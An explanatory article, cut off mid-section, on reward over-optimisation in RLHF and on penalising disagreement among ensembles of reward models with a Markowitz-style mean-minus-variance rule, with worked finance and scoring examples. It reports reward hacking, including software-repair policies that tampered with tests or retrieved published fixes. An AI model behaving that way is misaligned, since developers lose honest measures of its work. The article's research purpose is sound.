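# Penalising disagreement among reward models: does a Markowitz-style mean-minus-variance rule curb over-optimisation?

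## What goes wrong when a language model is trained against a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is an estimate of the true reward, written r*, which is the quality the developers want but cannot write down as a formula. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and a language model trained against it for long enough starts to raise its score by exploiting the errors while its responses get worse.

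One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and score each response by the average of their scores minus a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the response's score. Harry Markowitz's rule for choosing investments has the same form, with expected return in place of the average score and the variance of the return in place of the variance of the scores. Whether the remedy works, and whether the resemblance to finance helps explain it, depends on how the scores are produced and how training uses them.

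### How preferences become a score

Before training against a learned reward, a language model learns to predict text in pretraining and usually learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Researchers call the resulting model the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule of behaviour. For a language model, it is the probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

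To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that outputs words and attach a "head" that outputs a single number. The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. Nobody gives either response a number. The numbers come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write as

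P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

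After many thousands of such corrections, the network can give a rough score to any response, including kinds that no annotator saw. Human annotators agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between summaries, and these models correctly predicted 66% to 71% of held-out choices, depending on the model's size.

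### How training uses the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

The alternative changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. They add a charge for moving away from the reference policy, so that the policy maximises

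E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts its weight on responses that the reference policy would seldom write. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

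*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this objective as π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the solution multiplies that response's probability, relative to a correctly scored response, by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 for β = 1, 148 for β = 0.2 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A large β limits the damage, but it penalises moves towards better responses as much as moves towards overrated ones. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection to relying on the KL penalty alone, since developers want the policy to leave its starting point wherever they can be confident of an improvement.

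Best-of-n sampling also moves away from the reference policy, by a distance usually measured as log n − (n−1)/n. The formula comes from ranking responses by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that the rank of a single draw from the reference policy is uniformly distributed. The highest rank among n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n − (n−1)/n. The distance grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, from 1.8 nats at 16 samples to 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000.

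Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though papers had for years treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, as with long free-form answers.

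### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, which many authors call reward hacking, occurs when further optimisation raises the learned score while the true reward stalls or falls. In practice, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the training reward keeps climbing and the run seems healthy, but separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than before, and rare words repeated because they trigger a quirk of the reward model.

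Measuring the effect requires a true reward to compare against, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a simulation instead. It treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT models, as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on human labels, and used the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then flattened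 and fell.

They fitted a curve to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, set the gold score to zero at the start, and let a and b be constants that differ between the methods:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the result is no better than the initial policy. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Its slope is infinite at the origin, where Gao and colleagues say it probably fails. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it at n = 60,000.

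In both methods b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold score of a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL distance as that of the smaller one. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so KL distance is of little use for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods.

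The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It affected the gold score only by halting the policy sooner, as early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

If the proxy's errors were well-behaved random noise, selecting overestimated responses would leave the gold score behind the proxy score but still rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gold score's decline to responses that drift outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even at lengths where longer answers are no longer better.

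The simulation's gold reward model is itself a network, so the experiment misses any gap between what annotators mark and what people want. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, and the paper lists correlation between reward models as a reason its results might not carry over to human labels. Both omissions matter for ensembles, because an ensemble helps only where its members' errors differ.

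Later work has revised the picture mainly on the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may move from its starting point. The argument treats the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation s. The gain is then capped by the lower of two limits. First, a policy that stays within K nats of a starting policy chosen independently of the rewards can gain at most s·√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of them suits a given prompt, the policy has at most N = 2pM to choose from. Even if their true rewards were known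 exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N normal draws lies about s·√(2 log N) above the mean.

They tested how the law depends on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score tracked √log M closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for clean labels and around 0.95 for noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fits practically as well (0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only a quarter. The close fit is a little surprising, because the derivation assumes that no response carries information about another, whereas real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. In practice, K should grow in step with log M. A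 developer who collects ten times the data can safely optimise by about 2.3 more nats, but over-optimisation remains a problem beyond that point.

### Where learned reward models survive

Since 2025 many developers have moved their most intensive training away from learned rewards. In mathematics and programming a computer can check the answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the policy only when the answer passes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental reasoning model behind DeepSeek-R1, learned from rules for accuracy and format alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs that project, quotes the developers' explanation that they avoided a neural reward model because they found it may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a similar choice for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, whose training in science,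 mathematics and competitive programming used more than 5 million problems with reference answers or test cases.

Checkable rewards do not eliminate the problem. When Microsoft AI trained the same model to repair software, using real test suites to determine the reward, monitoring revealed policies that searched the internet for the published fix, retrieved it from the project's version history, or tampered with the tests. Much of what users want also has no check at all. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as the main limit of verifiable rewards, which suit only mathematics and code that are easy to verify.

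For the remaining tasks, a language model can replace the reward model as judge, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports abandoning conventional scalar reward models altogether. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the others the policy itself acts as a rubric-guided judge and is trained to judge better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a rubric judge with a rule-based check in a nine-to-one ratio, using the check to guard against reward hacking. A judge model can still make mistakes, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics make training depend strongly on the quality of whatever applies them.

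Preference-trained reward models are also still used. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains its judge for open-ended tasks on preference pairs, with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry one, to compare each response with a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, learned outcome reward models and generative judges, and describes the learned models as more open to reward hacking and the judges as more robust but noisier. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with a classical stage that trains the policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model, with a penalty on length. It calls Bradley-Terry scores "unbounded and noisy" and warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response. Learned scores are no longer central to training for reasoning, but they are still used for tasks where nobody can check the answer.

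### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. If its members make different mistakes, the others will probably not overrate a response that one member scores too highly. The spread of their scores, called disagreement, is then a warning sign that a single model cannot provide. This depends on the members being different, which developers can achieve in several ways.

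The least compute-intensive way to build an ensemble of reward models is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with identical settings; the seed changed only the starting values of the scoring head and the order of the examples. They gave every model the full dataset because training on less of it made each one worse. Other researchers accept that loss and use bootstrapping, in which each model learns from its own random draw of the comparisons, with some repeated and others missing.

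A more thorough method also varies the pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, with different seeds, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could build ensembles with or without a shared pretraining run. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model this many times.

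Most ensembles instead save computation by sharing weights among their members. *RewardUQ* (2026), a survey and comparison of methods, lists ensembles whose members share one pretrained network and differ only in their scoring heads or in their low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a frozen network. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single model and switches off random parts of it on each pass, so the scores vary. *RewardUQ* compared common designs for accuracy and for how well their stated uncertainty matched their errors. The size of the underlying model and its starting weights mattered most, and starting from a network already tuned as a reward model gave better results. But ensemble members that start from the same tuned network can share its mistakes, and the variance of their scores doesn't reveal a mistake they all make equally.

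## What does Markowitz's penalty do for an investor?

The financial rule goes back to Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952), which is about how an investor divides money among securities such as shares and bonds. The investor first forms beliefs about how each security will perform, then uses them to choose a portfolio, or set of holdings. Markowitz addresses only the choice and takes the beliefs as given.

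### Why expected return is not enough

Markowitz rejected the rule of maximising expected return because it never favours diversification, which means spreading money over several securities. Expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its securities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An investor who cares only about expected return can therefore do no better than to put all the money into the security with the highest one.

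Markowitz argued that spreading the money over every security that ties for the highest expected return doesn't repair the rule, because returns are too closely correlated. If they were independent, the law of large numbers would bring the actual result close to the expected one. But a recession hurts most companies at once, so some of the variation remains however many shares the investor buys.

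Markowitz therefore added a second criterion, the variance of the portfolio's return. In *Harry M. Markowitz*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, he recalls that variance "came to mind as a measure of risk" and that its dependence on covariances made the approach more plausible.

Let Rᵢ be the return on security i over some period, as a fraction of the money put into it, and let μᵢ be its expected value. The variance of Rᵢ is the average of (Rᵢ − μᵢ)², and its square root is the standard deviation σᵢ. The covariance of two returns, σᵢⱼ, is the average of (Rᵢ − μᵢ)(Rⱼ − μⱼ). It is positive when the two tend to beat or miss their expectations together, and it equals ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where the correlation ρᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1. If the investor puts a fraction wᵢ of the money into each security i, then

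- the portfolio's expected return E is the sum of wᵢμᵢ over all securities;
- its variance V is the sum of wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ over all pairs i and j, including each security paired with itself.

The number of holdings can matter less than how closely they move together. Markowitz judged a portfolio of sixty railway securities less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of sixty securities, each with a standard deviation of 20%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the portfolio's standard deviation is 6.8%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 14.3%, and adding a thousand more securities of the same kind would lower it only to 14.1%. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit on diversification the "law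 of the average covariance".

A portfolio is efficient if no other has a higher expected return without more variance, or a lower variance without less expected return. On a graph of risk against expected return, the efficient portfolios form a curve, now known as the efficient frontier. Markowitz said investors should choose a portfolio on this curve, but left it to them to look at the available combinations of risk and expected return and pick one.

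### From a frontier to a penalty

The 1952 article contains no penalty term. Later writers turned the choice of a point on the frontier into a single formula:

maximise w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw, with weights that sum to one.

The symbols have these meanings:

- w is the list of weights w₁, …, wₙ, the fractions of the portfolio's value in each of n assets;
- μ is the list of the assets' expected returns;
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with n rows and n columns that has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else;
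- the prime turns a column into a row, so that w′μ is the expected return E and w′Σw is the variance V;
- γ is a positive number, the investor's risk aversion.

As γ runs from zero to infinity, the solutions trace out the efficient frontier. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, note that an investor can reach the same portfolios by capping the variance and maximising the expected return under the cap. They find a cap easier to interpret than γ. (They also omit the one-half, so their parameter is half the γ used here.)

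*Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings* (Sharpe, 1990) uses an equivalent formula, which divides the variance by the investor's risk tolerance and subtracts the result from the expected return. Sharpe calls the subtracted term a "risk penalty". The remainder is the certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return that the investor would value as highly as the portfolio.

The penalty applies to the portfolio as a whole. Adding a little more of asset i raises it at the rate γ·Cov(Rᵢ, R), where R is the return on the portfolio, so the effect of an asset on the penalty depends on how its return moves with the returns on the investor's other assets. A volatile asset that tends to rise when the others fall can reduce the total penalty. This would be impossible if the investor penalised each asset for its own variance and added up the penalties.

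### A portfolio of two assets

Suppose one asset has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, another has 5% and 10%, and the correlation between them is 0.2. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.004. If w is the share of the money in the first asset, then

E = 0.05 + 0.03w and V = 0.042w² − 0.012w + 0.01.

The variance is lowest at w = 1/7, or about 14%. This mix has a standard deviation of 9.6%, below that of either asset alone, and an expected return of 5.4%. An investor who holds only the safer asset can therefore reduce risk and raise the expected return by moving a little money into the riskier one. At a share of 29%, the standard deviation is back at 10%, but the expected return is 5.9%. The efficient frontier consists of the mixes with between 14% and 100% in the riskier asset. The reduction in risk depends on the low correlation, because at 0.5 or above no mix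 would be less risky than the safer asset alone.

Maximising E − (γ/2)V gives w = 1/7 + 0.03/(0.042γ), capped at 1 if the investor cannot borrow or sell short (sell borrowed securities).

| Risk aversion γ | Share in the first asset | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 or less | 100% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 86% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 38% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 21% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
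| no upper limit | 14% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

With γ = 3, an investor with $100,000 puts about $38,000 into the first, riskier asset and the rest into the second. The expected gain is $6,100, with a standard deviation of $10,700. The penalty is 1.7 percentage points, which leaves a certainty-equivalent return of 4.4%, compared with 2.0% for the first asset alone and 3.5% for the second alone. At the best mix, the marginal penalty is 5.3 percentage points for the first asset and 2.3 for the second. Subtracting these from the expected returns leaves 2.7% for each asset, so the investor gains nothing by moving another dollar from one to the other.

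### Agreement with expected utility

The formula gives no reason to subtract the variance rather than some other measure of spread. Economists usually judge such rules by expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function U. For a risk-averse person U is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

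The penalised rule agrees with this theory exactly when the utility function is exponential, U(R) = −e^(−γR), and returns are normally distributed. Expected utility is then −e^(−γ(E − γV/2)), which is highest where E − (γ/2)V is highest. The one-half in the formula comes from this calculation.

If the investor has quadratic utility, U(R) = R − (γ/2)R², only the mean and variance of the return matter, whatever the shape of its distribution, because expected utility is E − (γ/2)(V + E²). Over the range where utility rises with return, the investor chooses from the efficient frontier. The extra E² term shifts the choice slightly. With γ = 3, the investor in the example would hold 34% of the first asset instead of 38%. Boyd and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that quadratic utility peaks at R = 1/γ, here a return of 33%, and beyond that the investor would prefer to earn less.

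With other utility functions and distributions, the rule can choose badly. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, discuss an objection by the insurance theorist Karl Borch and illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. Everyone should prefer B. But A has mean 10 and variance 225, while B has mean 20 and variance 625, so any penalty above 0.025 per unit of variance ranks A higher, because B's larger prize also raises its variance. Borch concluded that nobody should apply mean-variance analysis in practice. Johnstone and Lindley think he went too far, because the example shows only that no one can sensibly be indifferent between every pair of gambles with those means and variances. Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1959) has a chapter on semi-variance, an alternative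 that counts only shortfalls.

Markowitz defended the use of variance as a way to approximate expected utility. Expanding the utility function U to second order around the expected return E and averaging gives U(E) + ½U″(E)V, where V is the variance and U″, the second derivative, is negative for a risk-averse investor. The approximation is good when returns do not stray too far from their average. Levy and Markowitz tested it on historical returns in 1979, and Markowitz (2012) reports the results in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*. For logarithmic utility, the correlation between the approximation and true expected utility was 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies. It fell to 0.880 for the annual returns of 97 individual shares, which vary more, but was 0.998 for small portfolios of five or six of those shares.

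The approximation did worst for strongly risk-averse exponential utility, with correlations of 0.949, 0.855 and 0.447 at risk-aversion coefficients of 3, 5 and 10. The exact result for exponential utility still holds, but it assumes normal returns, which real returns are not, and it ranks portfolios by E − (γ/2)V, which can give a different order from the approximation U(E) + ½U″(E)V. Levy and Markowitz dismissed the coefficient of 10 as pathological, since an investor with that coefficient would prefer a certain 10% return to an even chance of a zero return or an unlimited one.

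Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, uses these results to argue that normal returns or quadratic utility are sufficient but, contrary to a common textbook claim, not necessary for the rule to work. The rule works if a careful choice from the frontier comes close to maximising expected utility for many risk-averse investors.

*A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (Whelan, 2026) adds theoretical support for Markowitz's rule when the investor can also hold a risk-free asset. Whelan expands the utility function around the wealth that the risk-free asset alone would provide, which does not depend on the portfolio. For any smooth concave utility function, the approximate solution contains risky assets in the same proportions as Markowitz's. Adding the next term of the expansion, which accounts for lopsided returns, changed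 the share of stocks in a portfolio of stocks and bonds by less than two percentage points in a century of American data.

### What the rule takes for granted

The variance in Markowitz's rule measures how widely the realised return could vary. The investor buys the portfolio and a year later earns a single return, which might be 6% or −15%. An investor who knew μ and Σ exactly would still face this risk, and errors in estimating them add to it.

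The rule also requires a full covariance matrix, which for 100 assets means 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. The investor can estimate these from past returns, since all the assets have a return for each past month or year and the investor can see which ones rose and fell together. Markowitz suggested starting with such estimates and then adjusting them by judgement.

The weights sum to one because the investor has a fixed amount of money, so buying more of one asset means holding less of another. The investor owns all the assets at once and receives the sum of their gains and losses. A good year for one asset can therefore make up for a bad year for another.

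A return is the money gained or lost per dollar invested, so 8% means the same for a railway share as for a government bond, and zero means the investor broke even. The size of γ depends on the units. If the investor writes 8% as 8 instead of 0.08, a standard deviation of 20% becomes a variance of 400 instead of 0.04, and γ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same portfolio. According to Markowitz, one critic rejected the mean-variance approximation because of a units mistake, having entered a 30% gain as 30 instead of 0.3.

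The rule also holds μ and Σ fixed while the investor chooses the weights. In a footnote to the 1952 article, Markowitz assumes that expected returns do not depend on the investor's portfolio. This is reasonable for someone with $100,000, whose orders are too small to move prices. A large fund pushes the price up as it buys, which is called market impact. Boyd and colleagues approximate the extra cost per dollar traded as the asset's volatility over the trading period times the square root of the fund's share of trading volume. For a fund that accounts for a tenth of the volume in a share with a volatility of 2%, the extra cost is about 0.6% of the trade.

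## How is the penalty applied to an ensemble of reward models?

In an ensemble, the variance is the spread of the scores that all the reward models give to a single response. An investor can estimate variance from past returns, but a response that the policy has just written has no history.

### The procedure

Coste and colleagues, who ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models, apply the penalty in four steps:

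1. Train K reward models for the same task, for example with different random seeds.
2. Sample a response y to a prompt x from the policy and score it with every model, which gives r₁, …, r_K.
3. Compute the mean m = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K and the disagreement v, which is the average of (rᵢ − m)² over the K models.
4. Pass the single number m − λv to the optimiser, where λ is a positive coefficient that the developer chooses.

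The rest of the training stays the same. In best-of-n sampling, the user receives the candidate with the highest m − λv. In PPO, the reward for a response y to a prompt x becomes m − λv − β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), so the KL penalty applies on top of the variance penalty. The reward models stay fixed while the policy trains. Setting λ to zero gives plain averaging. Coste and colleagues used values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5.

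The rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) first train a model of how the environment responds to actions and then train the policy inside that model. Such a policy tends to reach situations that the recordings do not cover, where the model may predict high rewards that would never occur. Yu and colleagues replace the reward r with r − λu, where u is an estimate of the model's error for that situation and action. They prove that if u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the policy's true return. In practice they compute u from the variance that learned models predict, a heuristic that need not satisfy the condition on u. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives r − λu as the generic form of such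 penalties and ensemble disagreement as the typical estimate of u.

For a language model, the environment is deterministic, because each new word is added to the text so far. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the uncertain quantity is now the reward. The penalty keeps its form, but u measures uncertainty about the quality of a response instead of about what happens next.

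### Five reward models and two responses

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A receives 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8, with a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 0.02. Response B receives 6, 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3, with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1.74. B has the higher mean only because the first model gives it a 6.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
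| Mean | 3.00 | 3.40 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.99 | 2.53 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.86 | 2.08 | A |
| Lowest score (worst-case rule) | 2.80 | 2.50 | A |

B's mean is 0.4 higher and its variance is 1.72 higher, so the choice flips at λ = 0.4/1.72, or about 0.23. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squares by K − 1 instead of K, which makes both variances a quarter larger and lowers the flip point to about 0.19.

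The penalty also changes what the policy gains by raising each model's score. If the score rᵢ rises slightly, m − λv changes at the rate

(1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)) / K.

For response B with λ = 0.5, the penalised reward changes by −0.32 per point added to the score of the model that gave 6, 0.38 for each of the two that gave 2.5, and 0.28 for each of the two that gave 3. Under plain averaging, every rate would be 0.20. Rewriting B to raise the first model's score to 7 therefore lowers the policy's reward, and the policy gains most by raising the lowest scores. In general, increasing one model's score stops raising the penalised reward once that score is 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point here.

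The same property counted against Markowitz's rule in Borch's lottery example, where a larger prize lowered the value of a ticket even though the prize was money the holder might receive. Here, though, the 6 is only an estimate of B's quality, and four other estimates are far lower, so it makes sense to distrust it.

However, variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally. A third response with scores of 0.8, 4.3, 4.3, 3.8 and 3.8 has the same mean and variance as B, and so the same penalised score of 2.53, although four of the five models score it higher than any of them scored A or B. The worst-case rule distinguishes the new response from B, giving them 0.8 and 2.5 respectively. But it ignores high scores, so B would still get 2.5 if the first model had scored it 60.

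With a large λ, the penalised score can fall below every score in the ensemble. At λ = 1, B gets 1.66, although every model scored it at least 2.5. Hahami and colleagues regard this as excessive pessimism, because no weighted average of the five scores could be that low. They also warn that the variance is poorly estimated from only a handful of models. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate with K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five models. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 models.

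### Variance or standard deviation

Several groups subtract the standard deviation instead. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean minus one standard deviation. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) subtract an adjustable multiple of the standard deviation from the mean and call the result a lower confidence bound.

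The two penalties, half the variance and one standard deviation, are equal when the standard deviation is 2. Below that point the variance penalty is smaller, and it almost vanishes when the models disagree only slightly. Response A, for example, loses 0.01 under the variance penalty and 0.14 under the standard deviation penalty. Above that point the variance penalty grows much faster. A developer who wants to ignore ordinary noise among the models and penalise only large disagreements therefore has a reason to choose the variance.

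An advantage of penalising the standard deviation is that rescaling the scores does not change which response is chosen. If every score in the example were ten times as large, the means would be 30 and 34 and the standard deviations would also grow tenfold, so any given multiple of the standard deviation would lead to the same choice as before. The variances would grow a hundredfold, to 2 and 174, and with λ still at 0.5, A would score 29 and B −53. If every score were instead a tenth of its original size, A would score 0.300 and B 0.331, so the variance penalty would choose B, even though the five models would rank the responses as before.

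A developer can prevent this by dividing λ by the factor that multiplies the scores. The KL coefficient β must be multiplied by the same factor, since rescaling the rewards otherwise shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. If λ is set to 1/(2β), the theoretical value that Hahami and colleagues derive, it adjusts automatically when β is corrected. An investor who writes 8% as 8 instead of 0.08 must likewise divide γ by a known factor, 100, but the right factor between two reward models is often unclear.

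### Scores without a zero

Unlike a financial return, a reward score has no natural zero, and it has a unit only in a limited sense. In the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by e, about 2.7, so a point would mean the same for every perfectly calibrated model. In practice, the size of the gaps between scores depends on the labels and the length of training. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, as in one of the settings of Coste and colleagues, even an obviously better response wins only 75% of its comparisons, and the ideal gap is log 3, or about 1.1 points. If all the labels are right, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on when training stops. A value of λ that suits an ensemble trained on one of these sets of labels may be far too large or too small for an ensemble trained on the other.

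The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

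Reward models can disagree about scores while agreeing on every comparison. Suppose five models score one answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and score another 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. All five predict that annotators will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Yet each answer's scores have a variance of 2, so each answer loses 1 point at λ = 0.5. Because both lose the same amount, the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them. It doesn't change PPO's optimal policy either, since *Controlling Sharpening* shows that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves that policy the same.

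Problems arise when the models have different zeros and also disagree about comparisons. Suppose we subtract 3 from the first model's scores for A and B in the earlier example. The model still puts B three points ahead of A, and its training loss is unchanged. Response A now has scores of 0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8, with a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 1.46. Response B has 3, 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 0.06. At λ = 0.5 the penalised scores are 1.67 for A and 2.77 for B, so the rule picks B. The worst-case rule also switches to B, by 2.5 to 0. The first model still favours B over A by much more than any other model does, but its lower zero brings its score for B close to the others, so B's variance no longer reflects that disagreement.

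The reason is the formula for the variance of a sum. If each model's score is a response-specific part dᵢ plus a constant Cᵢ for the prompt, then

Var(dᵢ + Cᵢ) = Var(dᵢ) + Var(Cᵢ) + 2·Cov(dᵢ, Cᵢ),

where variances and covariances run over the K models. Var(Cᵢ) is the same for every response to the prompt and drops out of the choice. The covariance differs from response to response and does not.

Real ensembles have this problem on a large scale. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and tested them on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public benchmark, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair they computed the variance of the ten scores for the better response, and the variance of the ten differences between the better and the worse response. The averages were:

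| Type of prompt | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the right-hand column would be twice the left-hand one. It is smaller in every row, and on reasoning prompts it is only 2% as large. Most of the disagreement in the raw scores is common to both responses and does little to show which is better, but a penalty on raw variance would still penalise it.

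### Giving the models a common zero

One remedy works during the training of the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues add a centring term to the loss,

η · average of ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²,

where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same preference as 0.5 and −0.5, but the first pair adds 529η to the loss and the second adds nothing. Training therefore moves every model towards a zero halfway between the two responses. The developers of *RewardUQ* use the same term and call it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, because without it the spread of the scores can be large for no good reason. The term acts only on training prompts, so the common zero on a new prompt depends on how well the network generalises.

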